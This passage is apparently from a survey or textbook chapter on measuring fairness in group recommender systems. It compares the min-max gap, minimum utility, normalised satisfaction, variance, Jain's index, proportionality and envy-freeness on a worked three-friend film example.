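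Masthoff and Gatt offer a model of how satisfaction might build up over a series of items. In their model, mood carries over from one item to the next, fades with time, and affects how much someone enjoys what follows. Each item has an impact, which is positive if the person likes it and negative if not. One version of the model works in two steps:

adjusted impact = impact + e × (d × old satisfaction − impact)

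new satisfaction = (d × old satisfaction + adjusted impact) ÷ (1 + d)

The share of the old satisfaction that remains is d, and e is how strongly mood affects the new experience. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 0.5 and two friends watch a film that would have an impact of 4 on each of them. The friend who arrives with a satisfaction of 4 ends up at 3.3. The friend who arrives at −4, after a run of bad films, ends up at −0.7, which is still slightly dissatisfied. If the model is right, one good film may not make up for several bad ones, and a system that compensates overridden members in later rounds may have to give them more than an equal share for a while.

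The evidence for the model is thin. Masthoff and Gatt fitted it to reports from 21 people who each did three short tasks, and chose the values of d and e separately for each person. A close fit proves little with so many adjustable values and so little data, and they warn that the values may not carry over to new data. The best values also varied between people, from mood having no effect on the next task to mood completely determining satisfaction with it.

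### When members accept a worse result

Many overridden members do not feel badly treated. Delic and colleagues classed 101 of their 200 participants as "losers" because the group's choice was relatively far from their own ranking. Of these, 53 were highly satisfied with the decision, compared with 71 of the 99 "winners". The labels exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Losers were those whose distance from the group's choice was at or above the median, so some had given up little, and "highly satisfied" meant at or above the median for satisfaction. Participants also did not have to go on the trip their group chose.

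The satisfied losers were more outgoing and agreeable than the dissatisfied ones, and more interested in social kinds of travel. They may have cared more about going together than about where they went.

People also give things up deliberately. In the kitchen experiment, 14 of the 53 people who divided the chores by discussion compromised for the rest of the group. One took the dishes because nobody else was likely to volunteer. Spliddit can't record this willingness. When it divides goods, it gives everyone the same number of points to distribute, so someone who hardly cares counts as much as someone who cares a great deal.

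People's enjoyment can depend on how much their companions enjoy themselves. Masthoff and Gatt asked 23 students to imagine watching a television programme that they liked a little while a companion loved it. More of them expected their enjoyment to rise if the companion was a best friend or someone they respected than if it was a classmate or someone they only did deals with. More also expected their enjoyment to fall if a best friend hated the programme than if a classmate did. The students were predicting their reactions to an imagined situation, and people are poor at predicting how strongly they will feel.

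Masthoff and Gatt suggest modelling this by moving each person's satisfaction towards that of every other member by a fraction of the difference between them. With a fraction of 0.2, u3's utility for the list i1, i2, i3 rises from 2.67 to 3.4, while u1's and u2's fall from 4.5 to about 4.13. The min-max gap shrinks by more than half, to 0.73. Nobody has measured the right fraction for a group of friends, but any positive value small enough to keep the members in the same order would make the gap smaller than the one calculated from the predicted scores. Overriding u3 would also make the other two enjoy the film slightly less.

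Some members who seem to accept the group's choice are only being polite. Masthoff and Gatt point to research on conformity, including Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. His participants got 37 per cent of very easy judgements wrong when the rest of the group gave the wrong answer, against 0.7 per cent in a control group. People may go along with a group in public without changing their minds. Delic and colleagues collected their satisfaction ratings through an individual online questionnaire after the discussion, which makes it less likely that the members who lost but said they were satisfied were just being polite.

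## The gap between the best-served and worst-served member

Delic and colleagues could ask people how satisfied they were because each group had already made its decision. A group recommender has to compare many possible lists before anyone has watched anything, so it needs a measure of unequal treatment it can calculate from predicted scores. The simplest measures compare only the member who gets the most from the list with the one who gets the least.

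### The gap, the ratio and the minimum

The min-max gap, the highest member utility minus the lowest, is 0 when the list serves everyone equally well. Stratigi, Pitoura and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential group recommendations based on satisfaction and disagreement scores*, call it group disagreement and also apply it to members' average satisfaction over several rounds. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, call it the Min-Max Difference and describe using it to compare how much exposure different groups of items get. When utility is the mean relevance of the list, the gap is a min-max relevance discrepancy, which is the difference in average rating points per film between the best-served and worst-served members.

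Two related measures come from *Fairness-Aware Group Recommendation with Pareto-Efficiency* (Xiao et al., 2017). The min-max ratio is the lowest member utility divided by the highest, so 1 means every member has the same utility. The minimum utility, which Xiao and colleagues called "least misery fairness", is the utility of the worst-served member. It differs from the Least Misery strategy, which scores each film separately.

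The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes both the minimum and the ratio as ways to quantify the gap between members, although the minimum does not compare them. Sacharidis (2019), in *Top-N Group Recommendations with Fairness*, defines fairness by the minimum alone, reasoning that the fairest list leaves no member very dissatisfied. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) links this idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how well they treat the worst-off.

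In the worked example, Average's list (i1, i2, i3) gives the members utilities of 4.5, 4.5 and 2.67. The gap is 1.83, and the ratio is 2.67 ÷ 4.5 = 0.59. The table repeats the calculation for turn-taking's list (i1, i2, i4) and for the best list for the worst-served member (i1, i3, i4).

| List | u1 | u2 | u3 | Mean utility | Minimum utility | Min-max gap | Min-max ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
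| i1, i2, i3 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 3.89 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 0.59 |
| i1, i2, i4 | 4.50 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 3.83 | 3.33 | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| i1, i3, i4 | 4.33 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.78 | 3.50 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

All three measures rank the list i1, i3, i4 as the fairest of these lists and Average's list as the least fair. Part of the improvement comes from making the best-served member worse off. Between the second list and the third, the gap shrinks by a third of a point, half from u3's gain and half from u1's loss.

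### Measuring members against their own best list

The table treats u3's low utility under Average's list as a sign of poor treatment. But even u3's own best list has a mean of only 3.5. Stratigi and colleagues therefore compare what each member gets from the group's list with what they would get from a list made for them alone:

normalised satisfaction = (sum of the member's scores for the group's list) ÷ (sum of the member's scores for their own best list of the same length).

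A value of 1 means the member could not have done better alone. Stratigi and colleagues say the division compensates for members who mainly give low scores.

In the example, the best possible total is 13.5 for u1, 13.5 for u2 and 10.5 for u3. With the list produced by Average, u1 and u2 each get their full 13.5, so their satisfaction is 1. Member u3 gets 8 out of 10.5, a satisfaction of 0.76, so the gap is 0.24.

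| List | u1 | u2 | u3 | Gap in normalised satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1, i2, i3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| i1, i2, i4 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| i1, i3, i4 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The fairest of the three lists is now i1, i2, i4, and its worst-served member is u2 instead of u3. This list gives u2 a film they would rate 1.5 instead of i3, while u3 gets nearly as much as any list could give them. Under i1, i3, i4, u3 becomes the best-served member. A designer who wanted to help the worst-served member would therefore help a different person depending on which version of utility the system used.

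Sacharidis also compares the group's list with each member's own best list, but by their contents and order instead of their totals, which ignore order.

### Whether one person's scores are comparable with another's

Which of the two tables is better depends on why u3's scores are low. u3 may be a harsh rater who enjoys a film scored 3 as much as u1 enjoys one scored 4. In that case the first table exaggerates u3's disadvantage, and dividing by u3's own best total corrects for it. Or the system may have found few films u3 would enjoy, in which case u3 is worse off and the division hides it. Under i1, i3, i4, u3 has a perfect satisfaction of 1 but would rate only one of the films 4 or higher, while u1 has a satisfaction of 0.96 and would rate all three that high.

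The scores alone do not show which explanation is right. Normalised satisfaction also has the same weakness as Spliddit's equal points, since it does not distinguish a member who hardly cares from one who cares a great deal.

Comparing raw scores can produce absurd results. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024), which studies fairness towards both the users and the items on a platform, measures fairness by the minimum normalised utility. It normalises utilities because otherwise a platform trying to equalise them would have to recommend an item to every user even if the item was worth almost nothing to any of them.

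Something similar can happen in a group. Suppose a fourth friend, u4, joins the other three and has a score of 0.6 for i5 and 0.5 for every other film. Whatever the list, u4 has by far the lowest utility. A system that maximised minimum utility would have to include i5, the film with the lowest mean score among the original three, to raise u4's total from 1.5 to 1.6. With normalised satisfaction, u4 already gets 0.94 from a list without i5, so the system can choose films that help someone else more.

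Normalisation removes only some differences in how people use a rating scale. Halving all of u3's scores would leave u3's normalised satisfaction unchanged, because the best total would halve too. Adding one point to each score would raise u3's satisfaction with Average's list from 0.76 to 0.81, even though the order of the films and the differences between their scores would stay the same.

One way to deal with both kinds of difference is to score each member's worst possible list 0 and their best 1. On that scale, the gaps are 0.56 for i1, i2, i3; 0.50 for i1, i2, i4; and 0.60 for i1, i3, i4. The last list, which was the fairest in the first table, is now the least fair. But this scale exaggerates small differences. If a member likes all the films almost equally, the difference between their worst and best lists still counts as a full point.

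Another option is to drop the scores and keep only each member's ranking. Kaya and colleagues tried both while developing an algorithm and found that rankings worked better than predicted scores. They suspect that the version with scores relied too heavily on the exact values. But rankings, like the Borda count, don't show how strongly members feel.

In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) question whether equal results are always the right goal. They point out that some users have such specific tastes that few items suit them, and argue that only users with similar tastes should expect recommendations of similar quality. Their measure therefore gives less weight to differences in quality between users with dissimilar tastes.

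That argument is more convincing for a platform, where users receive separate lists, than for a group. Measuring the friends' list this way would give the least weight to the differences between u3 and the other two, because u3's tastes are unusual. But u3 is the member whom most aggregation strategies override.

### Equality that makes everyone worse off

A low gap means that the members are all satisfied to the same degree, as Pitoura and colleagues put it, but that degree may be low. In the example, the set i3, i4, i5 gives utilities of 2.83, 2.83 and 3.00. Its gap is 0.17, and none of the other nine possible sets of three films has a smaller one. By this measure it is much fairer than i1, i3, i4, which has a gap of 0.83.

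The two lists differ by one film. Replacing i1 with i5 lowers u1's utility by 1.5 points, u2's by 0.67 and u3's by 0.5. All three friends are worse off, but the gap shrinks because the best-served member loses the most. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. A change that harms everyone can still make people more equal, yet it is hard to see whom it treats more fairly.

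The min-max ratio has the same problem. It rises from 0.81 to 0.94 when i5 replaces i1. Normalising the scores does not solve it either. The smallest gap in normalised satisfaction among the ten sets is 0.11, for {i1, i4, i5}, but every friend would get more from {i1, i2, i4}, which has a gap of 0.19.

Minimum utility is safer in this respect because it always falls when every member loses. It is 2.83 for the list i3, i4, i5, against 3.50 for i1, i3, i4. But it can also rank a list higher when one member gains a little and others lose a lot. For example, it ranks i3, i4, i5 above Average's list, although u1 and u2 would each lose 1.67 points and u3 would gain only a third of a point.

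In an experiment by Rampisela and colleagues, some measures of inequality gave their best scores when no user received a relevant item. The experiment covered all the users of a platform, each with a separate list of ten items, rather than the members of a group. Using four datasets of music, videos and films, the researchers first gave every user ten relevant items, or as many as the data contained. They then replaced the lists of 10 per cent of users at a time with irrelevant items, until no user had a relevant one.

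By two measures, the recommendations were fairest at both ends of this process and least fair around the middle. One was the standard deviation of recommendation quality, which shows how far users typically are from the average. The other, which the researchers devised, was the average difference in quality between pairs of users, weighted by how similar the two users are. A platform that served everyone badly therefore scored as well on both measures as one that served everyone well.

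Rampisela and colleagues had expected this and consider it a strength of the measures. Everyone gets the same quality at both ends, so a measure of inequality should be low at both. They criticise measures such as the Gini index, whose scores steadily worsened as the lists deteriorated, for mixing falling quality with rising inequality. The Gini index is also undefined when every user scores zero, because it divides by the average score.

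The experiment did not include the min-max gap, but its behaviour can be worked out. Suppose that users with relevant lists score 1 and the others score 0. The gap rises from 0 to 1 when the first user loses their relevant list, and stays at 1 until the last user loses theirs, when it returns to 0. Minimum utility falls to 0 with the first loss and stays there. The ratio ends as 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

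Rampisela and colleagues measure inequality and quality separately, which is reasonable because a list can be unequal and good, or equal and bad. If a single number combined the two, it would be hard to tell which had changed. It is risky, though, to call the inequality measure "fairness" and then choose a list by that number alone.

### When the gap and the ratio disagree

The gap and the ratio put the three lists in the first table in the same order, but they can give different results when lists differ in overall quality. If one list gives two members utilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.1, the gap is 0.3 in both cases. The ratio is 0.67 for the first list and 0.25 for the second, because 0.3 is a larger share of 0.4 than of 0.9.

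Real recommenders can also have nearly the same gap but differ in average quality. In earlier work on demographic groups, Rampisela and colleagues tested two versions of a language model that recommended music, one of which received each user's age, gender and country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the best-served and worst-served group was 0.99 for one version and 1.00 for the other. The standard deviations were 0.179 and 0.178. Average recommendation quality was 0.31 for the better version and 0.21 for the worse one. The Gini index, which takes the average into account, was 0.29 for the better version and 0.36 for the worse one.

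The ratio is only meaningful if zero on the scale means a member gets nothing of value. Adding one point to every score in the worked example would leave the gap for Average's list at 1.83 but raise the ratio from 0.59 to 0.67. A scale from 1 to 5 stars has no natural zero, so a ratio of star ratings depends partly on where the scale starts. The gap depends instead on the size of the units. It is 1.83 for Average's list if utility is a mean and 5.5 if it is a total, so gaps from two papers are comparable only if both define utility the same way.

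The ratio is also uninformative when the worst-served member gets nothing, because it is then 0 however well the list serves everyone else. Zeros are common in offline tests, which usually count the items on a list that a member is known to like. Kaya and colleagues measured the share of each member's liked test films that appeared on the group's list, then calculated the ratio for each group. For groups of eight randomly chosen MovieLens users, the average ratio was 0.010 under Average and 0.016 under turn-taking. The highest average among the six methods they compared was 0.019.

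The ratio was exactly 0 in most groups, because about two of the eight members had no liked test film on the list. The averages therefore mainly reflect the few groups in which every member had at least one, and they do not mean that the best-served member of a typical group got fifty or a hundred times as much as the worst-served. In groups with similar tastes, where fewer members had no liked film on the list, the average ratio was 0.078 under Average and 0.105 under turn-taking.

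Rampisela and colleagues note a similar problem with the minimum. The lowest score among all the individual users of a platform may be zero for most systems, which makes it useless for comparing them. For demographic groups, they averaged the worst-served quarter instead of taking the single lowest value. A quarter of a group of eight friends would be two people, but in a group of three or four it is at most one, so the method offers no advantage over the minimum.

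### Members in the middle and larger groups

The gap depends only on the best-served and worst-served members. Suppose one list gives five friends utilities of 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 2.5, and another gives them 4.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The first list serves one person poorly and the second serves four poorly, but both have a gap of 2.0, the same minimum and the same ratio. Their mean utilities differ, at 4.1 and 2.9.

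In the worked example, two lists have the same gap even though one is worse for two members and better for nobody. Replacing i1 with i2 in the list i1, i3, i4 lowers satisfaction by a sixth of a point each for u1 and u2 and leaves u3 unaffected. The gap stays at 0.83 because u1 was the best-served member and u2 was tied with u3 as the worst-served, so the highest and lowest satisfaction fall by the same amount.

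Besides the gap, Stratigi and colleagues calculate how far each member's satisfaction falls below that of the best-served member. Under i1, i2, i4, this difference is 0 for u1, 0.19 for u2 and 0.05 for u3. The largest difference is the gap itself, but the full set also shows who is behind and by how much. Measures such as the variance also use every member's utility, but they do not identify who is worse off.

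The gap also tends to grow with group size, even if the system treats members just as carefully. Adding a member without changing the list can widen the gap or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it.

The expected size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that each member's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others, with every value equally likely. The utilities of n members divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces: one below the lowest utility, one above the highest, and n − 1 between them. The pieces have the same average length, 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the expected gap is

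(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1).

If members' utilities were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best-served and worst-served member would be 0.33 for two members, 0.50 for three, 0.67 for five and 0.78 for eight. A gap of 0.6 is therefore smaller than expected for a group of eight, while a gap of 0.4 is larger than expected for a couple. Real friends' utilities are not independent, because they all depend on the same list and friends often share tastes, so the exact values will differ. Comparing average gaps between groups of different sizes is still misleading without an adjustment for group size.

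Sacharidis tested artificial groups of two to eight MovieLens users and found that fairness, measured by minimum utility, became harder to achieve as groups grew, especially when members were chosen at random. Part of this effect is arithmetic, since the lowest of eight numbers is usually lower than the lowest of two. Longer recommendation lists made fairness easier to achieve because they had room for more members' favourites.

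Errors in the predicted scores add to the problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows mathematically that several common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people are too high on average when calculated from limited data. These include the variance and a measure based on the largest absolute difference. Random errors push some groups' estimates up and others down, which makes the groups look more different than they are.

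The same reasoning applies to the members of a group. Suppose a list serves everyone equally well, but the system's estimate of each member's utility has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The true gap is 0, but the calculated gap will average about 0.34 for two members, 0.51 for three and 0.85 for eight. The last is about as large as the gap for i1, i3, i4 in the first table. Predicted scores tend to be less extreme than real ratings, which may partly offset this effect.

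*A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* warns that minimum utility is also sensitive to errors, because it depends on a single member. If the system underestimates how much one person will like the list, that person may appear worst-served, and an algorithm that tries to raise the minimum will help someone who did not need it.

### Reporting the gap with other figures

Researchers who use the gap rarely rely on it alone. Stratigi and colleagues design their system to aim for both a high mean satisfaction and a small gap, because a high mean can hide one person's dissatisfaction. Kaya and colleagues report the mean, the minimum and the ratio. *Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback* (2026) pairs the group's mean satisfaction with two measures of how evenly satisfaction is spread among the members.

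Judging methods by the gap alone can favour one with low mean satisfaction. Stratigi and colleagues compared six methods on artificial groups of five, built from film and book ratings. One method, RP80, gives 80 per cent of its weight to agreement among the members and 20 per cent to their mean score. In groups whose members stayed the same throughout, RP80 produced the smallest gaps of the six methods but also the lowest mean satisfaction. The Average method was among the best for mean satisfaction and among the worst for the gap.

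The minimum utility shows whether a small gap comes from serving everyone well or everyone badly. The gap shows differences between members that the minimum misses. Utilities of 4.5, 4.5 and 2.67 have the same minimum as utilities of 2.67, 2.67 and 2.67, but u3 has more reason to feel overridden in the first case. Many of the people who divided snacks with Spliddit reacted to this kind of comparison.

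For a single group, the ratio adds little to the gap and the minimum because it can be calculated from them. The minimum plus the gap is the highest utility, and the minimum divided by the highest utility is the ratio. For Average's list, the highest utility is 2.67 + 1.83 = 4.5, so the ratio is 2.67 ÷ 4.5 = 0.59. The mean is a more useful third figure because it is the only one of these measures that changes when a member in the middle gains or loses.

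Combining the figures into one score brings back some of the old problems. Stratigi and colleagues calculate an F-score, the harmonic mean of mean satisfaction and 1 minus the gap, which is high only when both are high:

F = 2 × mean satisfaction × (1 − gap) ÷ (mean satisfaction + 1 − gap).

RP80 has the lowest F-score of the six methods in every test with a stable group, so the formula penalises a method that achieves equality by sacrificing too much satisfaction. But it can still favour a list that is worse for everyone. For example, if one list gives two members a satisfaction of 0.95 and 0.65, and another gives them 0.80 and 0.62, both members are more satisfied with the first list, but it has the lower F-score (0.75 against 0.76).

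It is safer to discard some lists before looking at the gap, namely any list for which another is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. No member has a reason to prefer the discarded list. Economists call the remaining lists Pareto efficient, the term in the title of the paper by Xiao and colleagues. Of the ten possible sets of three films, this removes seven, including i3, i4, i5 and i1, i4, i5, and leaves the three in the first table. With a realistic number of films, a system cannot check every list, but it can still check whether swapping one film for another would benefit everyone.

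Among the remaining lists, narrowing the gap always lowers some member's utility. Going from Average's list to i1, i3, i4 cuts the gap from 1.83 to 0.83 and raises u3's utility by 0.83. It also lowers u1's utility by 0.17 and u2's by 1, so u2 loses more than u3 gains.

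## Other measures of unequal treatment

Measures that use every member's utility can distinguish between lists that have the same gap, ratio and minimum. For example, suppose one list gives five friends utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Both lists have a gap of 1 and a mean utility of 0.5, but the first gives one person a utility of 0 and the second gives two people a utility of 0.

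### Variance and pairwise disagreement

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = (sum of (member's utility − mean utility)² over the members) ÷ number of members.

In the first list, two members are 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 5 = 0.1. In the second, four members are that far away and the variance is 0.2.

Average pairwise disagreement is the average absolute difference in utility across all pairs of members. Five friends form ten pairs, and the average difference is 0.4 for the first list and 0.6 for the second.

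The two measures are closely related. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* writes the variance as the sum of squared differences between pairs of members, divided by the square of the number of members. This gives the ordinary variance if each pair is counted once, and double that if each pair is counted in both directions, so two programs using the same formula may give different values.

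Variance squares differences, so large ones count for more than they do in average pairwise disagreement, and the two measures can rank lists differently. Suppose one list gives five friends scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, and another gives them 4, 4, 4, 1.8 and 1.8. The first list, which serves one friend very badly, has the higher variance (1.44 versus 1.16), but the second, which serves two friends less badly, has the higher average pairwise disagreement (1.32 versus 1.2).

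For the three friends in the worked example, both measures rank the lists in the same order as the gap does. The table uses mean relevance as utility and includes Jain's index, a third measure that uses every member's utility.

| List | Variance | Average pairwise disagreement | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1, i2, i3 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.953 |
| i1, i2, i4 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.984 |
| i1, i3, i4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.989 |

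In a group of three, average pairwise disagreement gives no information beyond the gap. The two smaller differences always add up to the largest, so the average is two-thirds of the gap. This measure becomes useful in groups of four or more.

It also matters whether a system measures disagreement about the list or about each film. *Group Recommendation: Semantics and Efficiency* (2009) proposes scoring each item by both its relevance to the group and the members' disagreement about it. It reports from a study on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk that including disagreement was critical to good recommendations. In the worked example, however, the film with the most disagreement is i4, which u3 loves and u2 dislikes. Averaging the pairwise disagreement over the films gives 1.22 for i1, i2, i3; 1.78 for i1, i2, i4; and 1.56 for i1, i3, i4. Average's list now looks the fairest because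 the friends disagree least about its films, even though u3 is on the losing side of the disagreement every time.

Variance also has a limitation, because it treats deviations above and below the mean alike. A list that gives four friends 4.5 and one friend 2.5 has a variance of 0.64, as does a list that gives one friend 4.5 and the other four 2.5. Average pairwise disagreement is 0.8 for both lists.

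Papers often report 1 minus the variance, so that higher values mean more fairness. *Fairness-Aware Group Recommendation with Pareto-Efficiency* does this, and Pitoura and colleagues give the same formula with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale the variance is at most 0.25, so the fairness score is at least 0.75. *Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback* applies the formula to unscaled ratings and notes that the result has no lower limit. Readers need to know the scale to interpret a score, since Average's list scores 0.25 with utilities on the original scale and 0.97 after dividing them by 5.

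### Jain's index

Jain's index avoids this problem because changing the units does not affect it. The formula comes from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, a paper about sharing computer systems and networks:

Jain's index = (sum of utilities)² ÷ (number of members × sum of squared utilities).

For Average's list, the total relevance is 13.5 for u1, 13.5 for u2 and 8 for u3. These totals sum to 35 and their squares sum to 428.5, so the index is 35² ÷ (3 × 428.5) = 0.953. Using means instead of totals would leave the index unchanged but divide the variance by nine.

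The index is 1 when everyone gets the same. The original paper illustrates lower values with $20 shared among 100 people. If ten people get $2 each and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.1, which fits the intuition that the division is fair to 10 per cent of the 100 people.

That reading does not suit film scores well, where everyone gets something. The paper proves that if the worst-served person gets a fraction r of what the best-served person gets, the index is at least 4r ÷ (1 + r)². The min-max ratio for Average's list is 0.59, so the index could not be below 0.93 whatever the third member got. This is why the three lists look so similar in the table. The differences are easier to see in the distance from 1, which shrinks from 0.047 for Average's list to 0.011 for i1, i3, i4.

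The index also equals the squared mean divided by the sum of the squared mean and the variance, so the same variance lowers the index less when the group's mean is higher. The index is 0.963 when four friends are at 4.5 and one is at 2.5, and 0.929 when one is at 4.5 and four are at 2.5. It therefore distinguishes the two lists even though their variances are equal.

Unlike the variance, the index can also be broken down to show who has less than a fair share. The paper calculates a "fair allocation mark", the sum of squared utilities divided by the sum of utilities, and compares each person with it. For Average's list, the mark is a total of 12.24. u1 and u2 each have 110 per cent of it and u3 has 65 per cent. The index is the average of these three percentages. It rises if someone below the mark gains a little and falls if someone above it does.

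Like the min-max ratio, Jain's index needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding one point to every film score would raise the index for Average's list from 0.953 to 0.970 without changing any difference between the friends.

The index can also rise when everyone becomes worse off. The paper proves that giving everyone the same extra amount never lowers the index, so taking the same amount from everyone never raises it. But the index can rise when members lose different amounts. The list i3, i4, i5 is worse for all three friends than i1, i3, i4, yet its index is higher, at 0.999. Its variance is only 0.006 and its average pairwise disagreement is 0.11, so it also scores better on those measures.

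### Whether each member gets something they like

Another way to measure fairness is to check whether each member got enough, without comparing members. In *Recommending Packages to Groups*, Qi, Mamoulis and colleagues studied packages of items that a group uses together, such as a restaurant and then a bar. They call a package fair to a member if it contains at least one item that ranks near the top of that member's preferences. They reason that someone who finds one such item will tolerate others chosen for somebody else.

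*Fairness in Package-to-Group Recommendations* (Serbos, 2017) generalises this idea as m-proportionality. A member likes an item if it is in the top Δ per cent of all items by that member's own scores. The m-proportionality of a list is the share of members who like at least m of its items. *Enumerating Fair Packages for Group Recommendations* (Sato, 2021) reports the number of members instead of the share.

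There are five candidate films, so if Δ is 20 per cent, each friend counts as liking only their favourite, which is i1 for u1 and u2, and i4 for u3. Average's list lacks i4, so its 1-proportionality is two-thirds, while the other two lists score 1. If Δ is 40 per cent, each friend counts as liking their top two films. All three lists then score 1, because Average's list includes u3's second favourite, i3, although u3 would rate it only 3.0.

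Raising m to 2, with Δ still at 40 per cent, changes the result again. The lists i1, i2, i3 and i1, i2, i4 both score two-thirds, because each contains both of u1's favourites and both of u2's, but only one of u3's. The list i1, i3, i4, which was the fairest of the three by the gap, the variance and Jain's index, scores only one-third, because u3 is the only friend with two favourites in it.

An example from Sato shows how the satisfaction measured for a group depends on Δ, the cutoff for what counts as liked. Everyone in a car except one person prefers pop to jazz and jazz to rock, and the last person has the opposite order. Sato suggests jazz as the amicable choice. If only a person's favourite genre counts as liked, jazz satisfies nobody and pop satisfies all but one. If the top two genres count, jazz satisfies everyone.

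Kaya and colleagues define a similar measure, zero-recall, as the share of members for whom the list contains no relevant item, so 0 is the best score. With a threshold of 4, zero-recall is one-third for Average's list, which has no relevant film for u3, and 0 for the other two lists.

Kaya and colleagues point out that zero-recall and 1-proportionality sum to 1, but this holds only if both use the same definition of a liked item. When Δ is 40 per cent, Average's list has a 1-proportionality of 1 and a zero-recall of one-third, because u3's second-best film counts as liked under 1-proportionality but falls short of the score of 4 required for zero-recall. Defining liked items by rank can overstate what the list offers someone with few good options, while a fixed threshold can understate what it offers a harsh rater.

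In offline tests, zero-recall also depends on how much the researchers know about each member. Every method that Kaya and colleagues tested had a lower zero-recall on song downloads than on film ratings. They suggest this may be because the test data contained an average of 28.9 relevant songs per user, compared with 19.1 relevant films.

A list may also be too short to satisfy everyone. Serbos used groups of eight and packages of four items by default. If no two members like the same item, a package of four can satisfy at most four of the eight, so 1-proportionality cannot exceed 0.5 and 2-proportionality cannot exceed 0.25.

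These measures only count members who pass a threshold, so they ignore everything else on the list. Suppose the friends replace three films that each of them would rate 3.9 with one they would all rate 4 and two they would all rate 1. Zero-recall improves from 1 to 0, but everyone's mean relevance falls from 3.9 to 2.

These measures also ignore strong dislikes, such as u2's score of 1.5 for i4. A small study by Serbos suggests that such dislikes matter. Ten students rated 70 films. Then, in overlapping groups of two to four, they discussed packages of films and scored each package by how many members it satisfied. Packages chosen to maximise 1-proportionality scored highest, but those chosen by Least Misery came second, ahead of those chosen by average rating. Serbos concludes that people judge a package mainly by the items they like, but that the items they dislike also matter a great deal.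 The study's design favoured proportionality because it asked groups how many members were satisfied, and ten students are too few to settle the question.

### Envy when everyone gets the same list

In economics, a division is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. Similarly, on a platform where users receive separate lists, a user envies another if the other user's list would suit them better than the one they received.

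Envy-freeness is of no use for a group recommender. All members receive the same list, so nobody can prefer someone else's, and even the most one-sided recommendation counts as envy-free.

All members of a group receive the same list, so Serbos defines envy by how much each member likes an item compared with the others. A member is envy-free for an item if their score for it is in the top Δ per cent of the group's scores for that item. The m-envy-freeness of a list is the share of members who are envy-free for at least m of its items. In a small group with a Δ of 5 per cent, only the person with the highest score for an item is envy-free for it.

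By this rule, u1 and u2 tie for the highest score on i1, i2 and i3, and u3 has the highest score on i4. The 1-envy-freeness is two-thirds for Average's list and 1 for the other two. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* notes that a group cannot be free of envy on every item, which is why the definition requires only m of them. Ties are an exception, since members who all give an item the same score are all envy-free for it.

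A member can be envious in this sense and still be well served. If one friend would rate every film on the list 5 and another would rate them all 4.9, the second is not envy-free for any of them. A harsh rater may also never give a film the highest score in the group, however much they enjoy it. Proportionality avoids this problem by comparing each member's scores only with that member's other scores.

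Envy-freeness can rise when a film on the list is replaced with one that everyone dislikes. Suppose a sixth film, i6, has scores of 0 from u1 and u2 and 0.5 from u3. Replacing i3 with i6 in Average's list lowers u1's and u2's totals by 4 points each and u3's by 2.5. But u3 now has the highest score for one film on the list, so 1-envy-freeness rises from two-thirds to 1.

The two measures often agree in practice. Serbos tested them on places in Phoenix, Arizona, from the review site Yelp, using groups of people chosen for their dissimilar tastes. Packages built to maximise 1-proportionality were essentially as envy-free as packages built to maximise envy-freeness. But when each package had to include one place from each of several categories, those built to reduce envy gave somewhat fewer people a place they liked.

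### Where the good items come in the list

The lists i1, i2, i4 and i1, i4, i2 contain the same films, so every measure described so far gives them the same score. But the second list puts i4, a good film for u3, one place earlier.

Kaya and colleagues show the difference with running totals. After two films, the order i1, i2, i4 has given u1 and u2 9.5 points each and u3 only 5. The other order has given the three users 9, 6.5 and 7.5 points. The gap is then 4.5 for the first order and 2.5 for the second, and Jain's index is 0.934 and 0.982 respectively. Calculating an ordinary measure after each film is therefore one way to take order into account.

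Another is to build order into each member's utility. Discounted first hit depends only on the position of the first item that a member likes:

discounted first hit = 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1).

A user's score is 1 if the first item they like is at the top of the list, 0.63 if it is second, 0.5 if it is third, and 0 if the list has no item they like. With a threshold of 4, u1 and u2 both score 1 under either order, because both like i1, which comes first in both. u3 scores 0.5 when i4 is third and 0.63 when it is second.

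Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) counts all the items a member likes. Each item adds 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1), and nDCG divides the total by the highest total the member could get from a list of that length. The table gives nDCG for three orders of the same films.

| Order | u1 | u2 | u3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1, i2, i4 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| i1, i4, i2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
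| i4, i1, i2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

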